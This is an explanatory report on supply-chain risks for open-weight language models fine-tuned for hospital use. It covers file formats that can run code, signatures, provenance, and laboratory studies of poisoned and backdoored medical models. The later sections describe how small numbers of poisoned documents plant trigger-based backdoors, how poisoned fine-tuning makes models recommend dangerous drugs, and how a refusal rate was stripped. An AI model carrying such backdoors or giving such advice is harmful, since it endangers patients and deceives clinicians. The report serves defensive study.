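# Supply chain integrity for fine-tuned open-weight models in hospitals and other regulated sectors

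## The parts of an open-weight model and the route to a hospital

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not its developer has published the training data and code. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and even a fairly small language model has billions of them. People usually get these models from a hub, a public site where developers publish them. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,107,935 model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest hub.

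A hospital may want an open-weight model because it can run the model on its own machines, which keeps patient notes in the building, and train it further on its own doctors' writing. The drawback is that nobody else is responsible for the whole model. One company usually trains, hosts and repairs a closed model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that open-weight models more often come out of many rounds of modification and redistribution, often across jurisdictions. Any party along the way can introduce harmful behaviour, and working out afterwards who is accountable is hard.

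In a hypothetical case, a software vendor downloads an open model with 8 billion parameters and fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller, specialised set of texts) to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a family doctor what happened to a patient in hospital and which medicines to continue. A hospital buys the fine-tuned model and adapts it again on its own notes. The hospital's server has too little memory for the full model, so an outside contractor supplies a compressed copy, which the wards then use. The original developer published none of the weight files now on the server.

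### What a model repository contains

A hub stores each model in a model repository, a folder with a recorded history of changes. Some of the files are plain data, but others are programs or can contain them.

| Part | What it does | Can it carry code that runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in pickle format | Hold the trained numbers | Yes, when someone loads the file |
| Weights in safetensors format | Hold the trained numbers | No |
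| Weights in GGUF format | Hold the numbers, settings, tokenizer and usually the chat template in one file | The numbers cannot; the template is a program |
| Settings | Give the number of layers, vocabulary size and so on | No |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into the units that the model reads | Usually not, though some repositories add Python code for it |
| Chat template | Formats each conversation before the model reads it | Yes, at every call |
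| Custom code | Defines model parts that the standard software lacks | Yes, with the user's full privileges |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of extra weights to a base model | Only if someone saved it as pickle |
| Model card | Describes the model for human readers | No |

Pickle is Python's built-in method of saving an object to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, which a small interpreter carries out when someone opens the file. Some of those instructions import and call Python functions, so loading a pickled weights file can run arbitrary code, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns. The format is old and its dangers are well known, but it is still common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) found pickle files in about 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025.

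PyTorch, the software library behind most of these files, now opens them by default with a restricted loader that permits only a short list of functions. This helps a good deal, but of the 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues examined, 219 held at least one model that the loader blocks. Some libraries switch the restriction off so that their models keep working.

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 to fix this vulnerability. A safetensors file has a text header of at most 100 MB that describes the contents, followed by raw numbers, so it contains nothing to execute. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside security review found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, though it found some imprecision in the specification. Safetensors is now the default format on the hub, according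 to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). A hospital should still check the whole folder, because publishers who convert a model often leave the old pickle file beside the new one.

GGUF, which dates from 2023, puts everything needed to run a model into a single file. The specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, has optional free-text fields for the author, the base model, the purpose of the fine-tuning and the person who compressed the weights. The required fields cover technical details such as the architecture, so a valid GGUF file can have missing or false information about the model's origins.

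The loading software needs the settings file to determine what kind of model to build before it loads the weights. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the standard library splits models larger than 50 GB into several weight files, with an index that lists which file holds each parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model normally fits in one file.

Many people who run models have never opened the chat template, which turns a list of messages into a single sequence with markers to show who wrote what. The markers are needed because a language model only continues a sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text into which the tokenizer cuts its input, and has no built-in way to tell a user's message from a reply. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which different teams fine-tuned from the same base model. They use different markers, and either would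 perform drastically worse with the other's. A vendor who fine-tunes a model may therefore have a good reason to change the template, so a changed template is not suspicious in itself.

A chat template can be a separate file or a field in the tokenizer's settings, as AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers* describes; in GGUF it is part of the metadata. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small language with conditions and loops. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that the template runs at every call, before the model processes the user's text. In 2024 a flaw in one popular program for running GGUF models let templates execute code on the host computer. Sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed-off environment, fixes that, but it does not stop a template from changing the text the model receives, which is what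 templates are designed to do.

Some models use layers that the standard library does not include, so their developers ship custom Python code to define them. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 36,697 (1.74%) of the Hugging Face repositories, including DeepSeek-R1's, one of the best-known open models. The code runs only if the user turns on a setting named "trust_remote_code". It can then do anything the user can do on that machine. Hugging Face advises users to specify an exact revision of the repository when they load such a model, so that the code cannot change between downloads.

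### Fine-tuning, merging and quantisation

Each of these steps writes new files.

Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights and produces a complete new set. A cheaper method leaves the base model unchanged and trains an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the software loads together with the base. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* gives the example of BERT, an older language model, which takes up about 420 MB, while its adapter takes up about 260 KB. An adapter is useless without its base model, so it comes with a settings file that names the base. That file also has a field for the exact revision of the base, but the field is empty in both of the documentation's sample files, so they show which model the adapter belongs to but not which version.

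Merging adds the adapter's weights into the base model's and saves the sum as one full-size model. It runs a little faster and is simpler to hand over. It also cannot be undone from the merged file alone: whoever receives it can no longer switch the adapter off or inspect it separately. (People also use "merging" for blending two or more complete models into one, which produces a new set of weights too.)

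Quantisation converts the weights to lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory. According to a size table on Mintlify, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 takes 32.1 GB at 32 bits per weight and 4.9 GB in a common quantised version, which works out at roughly five bits per weight. In the usual procedure, which Qwen documents for its own 8-billion-parameter model, one command converts the published weights to the GGUF format and another quantises the result. This creates two new files before the model is run.

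The developers of base models typically publish only the full-precision weights. Volunteers and companies make most of the quantised copies, and Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories in April 2026. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends a separate repository for quantised versions, with a link back to the original. Uploaders make this link by naming the base model in the model card, and the hub then displays the new model as a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantised version of it, according to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*. The family tree on a model's page helps people find related models, but it is based on what uploaders write about their own work.

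### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short value computed from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. A good hash function also makes it impractical to find two files with the same hash, so two parties can compare a few dozen characters instead of 16 GB of weights. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing a model with 1.6 billion parameters takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, which suggests a couple of minutes for one with 8 billion.

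A hash on its own is useful only if it comes from a trustworthy source. If the vendor posts the file and its hash on the same web page, an intruder who can replace one can replace the other. A digital signature addresses this problem. The vendor computes the hash and signs it with its secret key. The hospital recomputes the hash from the file it received and checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the secret key approved exactly this file. The hospital still has to know whose public key it is using, and the vendor has to keep the secret key safe.

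### Integrity, provenance and good behaviour

Hashes and signatures answer a narrower question than people sometimes hope, and a buyer of the discharge-summary model really has three questions to ask.

Integrity means that the files have not changed since a stated party approved them. Suppose the vendor sends the hospital a signed list of hashes, and every file matches except the chat template. The hospital then knows that its template is not the one the vendor approved. It does not know whether someone tampered with the file or a technician saved it by accident, but it has good reason to stop and ask.

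Provenance is the record of who made a model, from which earlier model and data, and by what steps. A contractor with two versions of the hospital's model on disk might quantise the older one by mistake and sign the result. The integrity check would still pass, because the hospital received exactly the files that the contractor signed. To catch the error, the hospital needs a record that ties the output to its input, such as an attestation (a signed statement about how someone produced a file), though it must still trust the contractor to make that record accurate.

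A model can behave badly even when every hash matches and the record is complete and true. For example, its summaries may tend to leave out blood thinners that the ward has stopped, because the letters in the vendor's training data seldom mentioned stopped medicines. Nobody has altered anything, so only tests on realistic notes would reveal the fault. These checks can also pass if someone has deliberately corrupted the training data (poisoning) to give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A vendor that does not notice the poisoning will sign the model like any other.

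Hugging Face advises that a signed change to a repository guarantees where a file came from, but not that the file is safe. It also calls it "pretty safe" to trust a signed file from a user you know and trust. That seems fair for malware, but trusting a vendor is not enough to vouch for a model's clinical behaviour, since an honest vendor can have bad data. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) includes both problems among the supply-chain risks of open models: an attacker may swap a model for a malicious one, or a developer may train a model on poisoned data. A signature gives strong protection against the swap but only weak protection against bad data.

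### The chain, step by step

In the discharge-summary case the model passes through six steps, with five handovers between them.

1. The developer of the base model trains it and uploads the weights, settings, tokenizer, chat template and model card. Handover A: developer to hub.
2. The hub stores the repository and serves copies to anyone who asks. Handover B: hub to vendor.
3. The vendor fine-tunes the base model on clinical text and saves a full new set of weights, perhaps with a new template. Handover C: vendor to hospital.
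4. The hospital trains an adapter on its own notes and merges it into the vendor's weights. Handover D: hospital to contractor.
5. The contractor converts the merged model to GGUF and quantises it. Handover E: contractor to hospital.
6. The hospital loads the GGUF file on its server. The model drafts summaries, and doctors read and sign them.

The developer's hashes work only for handovers A and B. At step 3 the vendor writes new weights, which match nothing the developer published, so from there the hospital depends on the vendor's hashes, then on its own, then on the contractor's. The hospital also cannot check the last file by comparing its weights with those from step 4. The GGUF specification allows for weights that differ from the original's because of quantisation, and a hash cannot distinguish these expected differences from any others.

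Siddiq and colleagues describe three ways harmful custom code could enter the chain and reach a user. An attacker who hijacks the developer's account can publish a bad version under a trusted name at handover A. An attacker who uploads an altered copy of the model under another name needs the vendor to pick the wrong repository at handover B. An attacker could also interfere with a download or replace a stored copy at any handover. Gan and Ghodsi add insiders as a threat and mention an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Insiders matter here because every party in the chain keeps the files on its own disks between handovers, sometimes for months.

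Training data comes in at steps 3 and 4, from the vendor's collection and the hospital's records. It doesn't pass through any of the five handovers, so checks on the model files at those points don't cover it.

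## Choosing a model and where to get it

A vendor or hospital first chooses a base model and where to download it. Chinese hospitals have been doing this on a large scale since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Many announced their new systems on WeChat, China's main messaging platform, which allowed researchers to count the announcements.

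### What Chinese hospitals have deployed

*Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 58 DeepSeek deployments in 48 of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals, based on searches of the hospitals' websites and WeChat accounts through June 28, 2025. The first deployment dates from February 10, 2025, and there were 37 within a month. Half of the 58 help with clinical documents, as the model in the discharge-summary case does, while 35 help doctors reach a diagnosis and 23 suggest treatments.

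Other counts are higher. Chen and Miao (2025), in *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals*, report nearly 90 hospitals in China's top tier, and the newsletter China Innovation Watch reports over 700 hospitals of all kinds. The count by Jiang and colleagues is the safest to use because it has a defined sample and search dates. All three counts cover only DeepSeek in China, so they don't show how many hospitals elsewhere run open models.

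Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, looked at which DeepSeek versions hospitals chose between January 20 and March 20, 2025. Of the 20 top-ranked hospitals in the country, 14 ran their model locally, and the other six are listed as "unknown". Ten lower-level hospitals also all ran theirs locally. Peking Union Medical College Hospital and four others in the top 20 used the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Smaller hospitals mostly used smaller versions, such as the 32-billion-parameter model at Gongyi People's Hospital and the 70-billion-parameter model at Rongxian Second People's Hospital.

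The name "DeepSeek" is a little misleading for these smaller versions. DeepSeek made them by training other developers' open models on text that R1 wrote, a method called distillation. Their full names are DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. So a hospital that announces a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model is almost certainly running Meta's Llama, an American model, with Chinese fine-tuning.

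Lv and colleagues also estimate the hardware each version needs. The second column below is the number of parameters multiplied by two bytes (16 bits, a common precision for published weights).

| Version | Size of weights at 16 bits | Graphics memory in the estimate | Estimated cost per year (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 8 GB | 50,000–100,000 |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 24 GB | 100,000–300,000 |
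| 70 billion | 140 GB | 40 GB | 400,000–1,000,000 |
| 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 160 GB | 2,000,000 or more |

In every row the graphics memory is far too small to hold the weights at 16 bits. The estimates make sense only if the hospital runs a quantised copy or keeps part of the model in slower main memory. If hospitals bought hardware on this scale, many are probably running files that somebody converted after DeepSeek published the originals. The lists give each hospital's version and deployment method, but not who converted the files or which repository or supplier they came from, which anyone checking integrity would want to know first.

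Hospitals also disclosed little about testing. Jiang and colleagues found that 21 of the 58 announcements mention an assessment before deployment, 13 give a result, and none explains how the hospital did it. A hospital can test a model carefully without announcing it, so these numbers measure disclosure, not testing. The same review covers 27 studies of DeepSeek on clinical cases, but none evaluated a model that one of the hospitals had deployed, and the median test set had only 21 cases.

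### Why institutions choose open weights

Privacy is the most common reason given for local deployment. In *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology*, Chang, Xu and Wei (2025), neurosurgeons at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, name data privacy and cost among the main obstacles to using language models in hospitals. They think open, cheap models such as DeepSeek help with both. According to Lv and colleagues, Chinese policy also pushes hospitals towards local deployment, as does the difficulty of removing identifying details from patient records before sending them elsewhere.

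Cost is a weaker reason to run a model locally than it looks, because the weights are usually free to download, though licence terms vary, but the machines are not. Lv and colleagues estimate that upkeep of a fully local system can exceed one million yuan (roughly $140,000) a year, though they also expect that cloud services can cost more than local machines over time. A hospital that drafts a few dozen letters a day may well pay less for a cloud service, while one with heavy, steady use may save money by owning the hardware.

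A hospital that holds the weights can also freeze them, meaning it keeps them unchanged. The provider of a closed model can retire a version whenever it chooses, and a hospital that tested that version then has to test again. With frozen weights, the model in use in October is the one that passed the hospital's tests in March, which makes it much easier to investigate a bad summary. However, a frozen model gets no repairs, and its information about medicines goes out of date. The software that runs it also still needs security updates.

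Whoever runs an open-weight model takes over work that the provider of a closed model would otherwise do. The hospital or its vendor has to establish who published the files, scan them for code, store the exact revision it tested, try the model on its own kind of notes, follow news of faults and decide when to replace the model. This work is easy to underestimate because the download is quick. Maor (2026) writes in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that organisations adopt open models for cost, privacy and control, and that many do not address the risks.

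### Routes to a model

A vendor or hospital has the most control when it downloads a model directly from a hub, because it chooses the repository and revision and can hash the files as they arrive. It is also solely responsible if it chooses badly.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer catalogues of open models that they host on their clouds. A hospital that uses one sends patient data outside its own systems, though the data need not reach the model's developer. Airbnb has a similar arrangement. It runs customised versions of Qwen, the open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the infrastructure of US-based providers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a news site's account of a congressional investigation. One of these models, which Airbnb fine-tuned, summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, a task quite similar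 to drafting discharge summaries.

Many hospitals will get an open model inside a product that they buy. Lv and colleagues, one of whom is affiliated with Digital Health China Technologies, describe a peritoneal dialysis model that the company worked on with the First Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University. The model combines the company's own technology with DeepSeek, and the partners named this base model. Vendors don't always do so. According to Bot Mutiny, Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an independent developer identified it. A hospital should therefore get the name and revision of the base model from any vendor before it signs a contract.

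Some developers publish models specifically for medicine. In 2025, Google released MedGemma, a version of its open Gemma 3 model with further training on medical text and images. It is available on Hugging Face and in Google's own cloud catalogue. Google presents MedGemma as a starting point that developers have to adapt and validate for their own purpose before any clinical use, so a vendor still has to do all the testing it would do for a general-purpose model.

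### Choosing between copies

The original publisher's repository is the natural place to start when looking for a popular model, because outside researchers mostly test those files and corrections appear there first. People often have sensible reasons for using re-uploaded copies, since the original may require registration, lack the format they need or have disappeared. It hardly matters who hosts a copy if its file hashes match the original's. If they differ, the vendor has to trust one more party, who could be an impostor using a familiar name.

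The choice of source is less obvious for quantised copies. Some developers, including Qwen, publish their own, and these are preferable when the right size is available. Otherwise, a vendor can use a volunteer's copy or avoid relying on a stranger by quantising the full-precision weights itself. In the discharge-summary case, no ready-made copy was available because only the vendor and the hospital had the fine-tuned weights. The hospital could have done the conversion in-house and avoided handovers D and E.

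The choice between a general and a medical model is mostly a trade-off between size and suitability for medical work. General models tend to be larger and newer, and have far more users to notice faults. Jiang and colleagues found R1, a general model, in all 26 deployments that disclosed a version. A medical model may need less fine-tuning and run on cheaper hardware, but someone has already trained it on medical data that the buyer usually cannot inspect, which adds another point where poisoned or poor data could have entered.

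Some large hospitals in China make their own specialised models. Fudan University's Zhongshan Hospital has one for cardiology, and Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai has one for children's medicine. Yicai Global's *Shanghai’s Top Hospitals Race to Deploy Medical LLMs* gives an incomplete count of around 300 medical language models in the country. With so many available, a vendor would do better to test two or three on the same set of realistic notes than to rely on a model's label.

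General hubs have nearly every open-weight model, often with a full revision history, but anyone can upload to them. Curated catalogues have a smaller range, chosen by a company that offers a contract and a support desk. That company may also repackage the files, skip revisions or withdraw a model, so a buyer should ask whether the catalogue's copy matches the developer's hashes. A catalogue listing also does not mean that anyone has tested whether the model can summarise a hospital stay.

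For the discharge-summary model, the cautious choice is to use the original publisher's full-precision weights in safetensors format, at a fixed revision, and have the vendor or hospital do any quantisation. The main reason to use a cloud company's catalogue instead is a lack of staff, since a small hospital with no one who can examine a model repository is probably safer with the company's selection than with its own.

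### Dependence on Hugging Face

Much of this traffic passes through one company, Hugging Face. On September 3, 2026, NVIDIA, the dominant AI chip maker, agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), says the platform has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, with over 200,000 companies among its customers.

Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer and would not require NVIDIA's chips. It is unclear how well that promise will hold, because NVIDIA is the platform's largest contributor of models and data and will compete with many of the other publishers on the hub it owns. Only a year earlier, Hugging Face had reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from NVIDIA because its founders wanted to keep the company independent (Nusca, 2026, *It's official*).

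The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let NVIDIA "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). As of December 4, 2026, NVIDIA still aimed to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*).

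For a hospital, the dependence on Hugging Face matters more than who owns it, and that dependence existed before the deal. An outage, a break-in or a change of terms there would affect many vendors at once. Publishers can also delete their own repositories. Huang's announcement contains no commitment about how long the hub will keep old revisions, so a vendor that saved only a link might later be unable to rebuild its product. The vendor can prevent this at little cost by storing the complete repository, with its hashes, on the day it starts work, and the hospital can ask for a copy.

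### The dispute over Chinese models

Anyone who chooses an open model in 2026 will probably consider a Chinese one, and may end up with one by accident. *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that China's Qwen was the largest family of models on Hugging Face in March 2026, with over 100,000 derivatives (Luong, 2026).

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on this trend. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to trace than equipment, because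 a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from.

The report has plenty of evidence that American companies use Chinese models, and Bot Mutiny's account gives the main figures. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading hub over the preceding year. Downloads are a rough measure, because one server may fetch the same model many times. The food delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families. The best American open model came tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. In a July letter to DoorDash, the chairmen acknowledged the models' competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

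There is less evidence that such a model endangers a company that runs it. The finding most relevant to a hospital, from independent researchers, is that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. Discharge summaries rarely mention such topics, but the finding suggests that a model can behave differently under conditions that ordinary tests don't cover, as the chairmen warn.

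Other items concern different harms. For about $4,400, testers cut the refusal rate of the newest open model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. That is alarming because criminals could use the model to attack hospitals, but a hospital faces this threat whether or not it runs the model. The charge that Chinese developers copied capabilities from American models concerns how they built their products, and is not direct evidence of whether the files are safe to run.

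Unlike Huawei's equipment, a local copy of plain weights also cannot send data over a network. A hospital that loads safetensors files on a server without internet access sends nothing to China. Custom code like that in DeepSeek-R1's repository could open network connections, so the hospital should review it or use software that does not need it.

The best-known defence of open weights, NVIDIA's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 24, 2026), predates the report. NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and 21 other organisations signed it. The letter came four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, but it does not directly mention China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI joined within days and Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up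 in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

The signatories argue that open models give customers control over their data and let them avoid dependence on a single provider. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while anyone can examine an open one. This second argument has some force, and it applies equally to Chinese and American weights, since researchers anywhere can download Qwen and look for faults. Open inspection is less reassuring about backdoors, because a tester may never trigger them. Many of the signatories also have a commercial interest. NVIDIA, for example, sells the chips that open models run on.

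The signatories concede that modified versions of open models are "difficult to trace or reverse", which is close to the chairmen's complaint. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, writes that the report's 12 recommendations include a standard for model provenance and an AI bill of materials (a machine-readable list of the models and data in a product). Either would help a hospital, whatever country its model came from.

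The chairmen also recommend barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. If Congress adopted this, the ban would apply to Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. It could also apply to private hospitals, because the US government counts healthcare as critical infrastructure. The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model has an American base and Chinese fine-tuning, so whether the ban covered it would depend on how the rule defined a Chinese model.

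An American hospital or vendor that picks Qwen today therefore takes on legal and technical risks, and should know how quickly it could switch. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace the Chinese models in most of its uses almost immediately, but that one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. A hospital would also need time to repeat its clinical tests.

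## What experiments show about poisoned medical models

An attacker could corrupt either the text used to train a base model or the clinical text used to fine-tune it, whichever base model a vendor picks. In the discharge-summary case, poisoning at step 1 happens before the vendor downloads anything and could affect everyone who builds on the same base model. Poisoning at step 3 or 4 affects fewer people but requires less access, since a staff member who can edit the training notes may be able to do it.

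Researchers have tested both routes in the laboratory. They broadly agree that a poisoned model can score about as well as a clean one on medical exam questions. Their results on how much bad data it takes to poison a model are harder to reconcile.

### Poisoning before the download

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 GB of text for training language models. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors than models trained on the original. But both performed equally well on the open benchmarks that developers routinely use to evaluate medical models.

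The measured effect was fairly small. According to a later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers rose by 4.8% when testers used adversarial prompts, which are written to provoke bad answers. Ordinary requests from a ward might well produce fewer harmful answers. NYU Langone, the health system where the team works, has described the study as putting misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but the paper's abstract describes only a simulated attack on a dataset. The experiment is not evidence that any model in public use contains planted misinformation.

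In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models are harder to poison. A figure like 0.001% suggests that they are, because larger models train on more text and an attacker would have to supply more poisoned text. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones more text, as developers normally do. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish when a trigger appeared in its input.

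At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, about a sixth of the share that Alber and colleagues used. The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 means the text is noticeably damaged, and the successful backdoors raised perplexity by more than 200. So a developer cannot count on more clean text to dilute poisoned documents, at least within this range of model sizes, which includes the 8-billion-parameter model in the discharge-summary case.

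Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the backdoor's output because it is easy to measure during training, but a doctor would spot it at once. A backdoor that made a model leave out one class of medicine might need more or fewer poisoned documents, and they leave that question open.

They also did not test whether these backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The developer does that training before publishing the model, and the vendor then trains it again on clinical text. In a related experiment, the team gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. More training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied from case to case.

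*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites less encouraging work by Anthropic, in which backdoors survived all three main methods of making a model safer through further training. Anthropic did not plant these backdoors during the original training, as Souly and colleagues point out, so the two results do not directly conflict. A vendor's fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor in the base model, but the vendor has no good reason to assume it will.

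An attacker can also tamper with a model by editing its weights directly instead of poisoning its training data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of attack in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*. Goh and colleagues warn that models edited this way can also keep their benchmark scores. A signature check would expose an edit made after signing, but not poisoned training data.

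### Poisoned fine-tuning data

The experiment closest to the discharge-summary case is in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from the US National Library of Medicine and the University of Maryland, took 1,200 real discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records from the critical care units of a Boston hospital. They shortened the notes with GPT-4, then used 1,000 for fine-tuning and 200 for testing.

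The models had to advise on COVID-19 vaccination, prescribe medicines and recommend diagnostic tests. The poisoned training answers discouraged the vaccine, included a dangerous combination of drugs or ordered unnecessary scans. The team fine-tuned eight models on clean answers and on poisoned ones. The table gives results for four of them. Each cell shows the rate after clean fine-tuning, then the rate after poisoned fine-tuning.

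| Model | Recommends the vaccine | Recommends the dangerous drug combination | Recommends an ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 49.5% → 97.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100.0% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 36.3% → 100.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 95.0% → 1.5% | 1.5% → 91.0% | 23.9% → 90.6% |
| PMC-Llama 13B (a medical model) | 88.6% → 2.5% | 1.5% → 74.1% | 23.9% → 84.6% |

Medical specialisation did not protect PMC-Llama, and Llama-3.3 was more susceptible than the older Llama-2 models. The pattern also held on 200 patient summaries from published case reports, which the models had not trained on. Yang and colleagues found that the models sometimes gave potentially fatal advice, such as suggesting MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers and ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease. The models could also write plausible reasons for their wrong conclusions, which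 makes the errors harder to catch.

These rates are alarming, but they required a lot of poisoned data. Harm rose with the share of poisoned samples in the training data, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only at about 75%. A hospital would have to be very careless to miss that most of its training answers were wrong. The results better fit a scenario the researchers also consider, in which an attacker deliberately fine-tunes a model to give wrong answers and publishes it for download. In the discharge-summary case, that risk arises at handover B, when the vendor picks a repository, and doesn't involve the hospital's own notes.

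Souly and colleagues got a different result when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference. Results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The two findings probably differ because the attacks had different goals. Yang and colleagues tried to make the model give every patient bad advice, so each clean answer in the training data worked against the attack. A backdoor leaves the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged, so clean examples do much less to counteract it. If that is right, the medical rates in the table are a poor guide to how many samples a medical backdoor would need.

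Some direct evidence on clinical backdoors comes from BadCLM, an experiment described in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026). It used four clinical language models that predict from MIMIC-III records whether a patient will die in hospital. The backdoored models kept their accuracy on clean records. The task is serious because a false prediction of survival could delay urgent treatment, but a model that outputs a risk category is simpler than one that writes a letter. *Poisoning the Genome* studies models of DNA, and examines corrupted training sequences as well as corrupted labels that could distort how a model interprets a patient's genetic variants.

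In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi (2026) argues that people who already work with a hospital's data could corrupt it, such as technicians, data analysts and staff who maintain electronic records. They would not need access to the model or the training software. Abtahi also argues that developing a model in-house does not make a hospital safe, since an insider can reach the data either way and the base model still comes from outside.

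A hospital has one advantage over the developer of a base model, which is that it can check its training data more closely. Base models are trained on datasets like the Pile, which is too large for anyone to read through. A hospital's training set is small enough for people to examine a good part of it, and the hospital can find out who wrote each note.

### Why benchmark scores miss the harm

Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o models fine-tuned only on poisoned samples, along with clean counterparts, on three common medical benchmarks: MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. All three use closed questions with a known answer, drawn from exams, clinical cases or research papers. The scores are percentages of correct answers, with the clean model first.

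| Fine-tuning task | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine advice | 81.9 → 78.9 | 73.6 → 69.9 | 64.3 → 62.3 |
| Medicines | 80.8 → 80.2 | 73.1 → 71.7 | 67.7 → 61.2 |
| Diagnostic tests | 80.2 → 81.5 | 72.4 → 72.7 | 61.6 → 64.3 |

Yang and colleagues describe these scores as being on the same level, which is a little generous. The medicines model lost 6.5 points on PubMedQA, where the standard error of each score is about 1.5 points, so the drop is probably not due to chance. But a buyer would not notice it, because they would have no clean version of the model for comparison. The score itself, 61.2, would not look odd either, since the clean model for diagnostic tests scored 61.6.

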